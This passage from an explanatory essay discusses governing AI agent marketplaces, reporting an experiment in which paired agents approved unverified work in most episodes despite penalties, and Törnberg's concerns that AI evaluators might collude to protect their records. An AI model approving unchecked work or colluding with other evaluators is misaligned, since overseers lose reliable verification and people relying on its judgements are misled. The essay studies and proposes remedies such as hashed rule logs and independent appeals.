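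Cahyono tried to stop 45 pairs of agents, from three models, that had already started approving unverified work. An unexplained penalty of 10 points had no significant effect. Both agents still approved unverified work in 66% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 100% without the penalty. Adding a message that named the violation reduced the figure to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models.

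Fixing the rule's underlying fault worked. Once the full logs could get through, the agents read them and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The penalty may have failed because it was too small, since it only cancelled the reward for a correct judgement, but a larger one would have punished agents for a problem the designer had created.

A marketplace could make a similar mistake by requiring a signed delivery note for every refund when the haulier issues only electronic receipts. If agents on both sides kept ignoring the requirement, the marketplace should check the rule before fining anyone. If the protocol could be amended, the agents could propose a correction themselves, but the procedure would have to stop them from voting to abolish proof of delivery altogether.

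Abuse is harder to correct than error because the rule-writer does not want to fix it. A marketplace that earns commission from dealers might make refunds due only after twenty days, appoint an arbiter who favours dealers, and keep the only complete log. Törnberg warns that authority over agents can become biased or come to be controlled by an interested group. He proposes recording decisions and the reasons for them, allowing independent appeals, and making an evaluator's authority depend on its performance.

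*Institutional AI* shows how part of the record could work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the rules at the start of each run and computed a hash from them, as Agora does for its protocol documents. Every entry in the enforcement log included the hash, which would make a secret change to the rules easier to detect. The office could use such a log to check whether the marketplace had applied its published refund rule, but this check would not detect bias in the rule itself.

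Törnberg also points out weaknesses in his own remedies. If evaluators need a good record to keep their authority, they may agree with one another to protect that record, and established evaluators may accumulate power. An appeal can repeat the original bias unless the appeal body is independent. This is a particular problem with language models, because a second agent built on the same model may make the same mistake. For scientific reviewing, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgements before they see each other's.

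The marketplace could choose its appeal panel in the same way, but somebody would have to pay for it. If an appeal cost the office more than €200, the marketplace's first decision would be final in practice.
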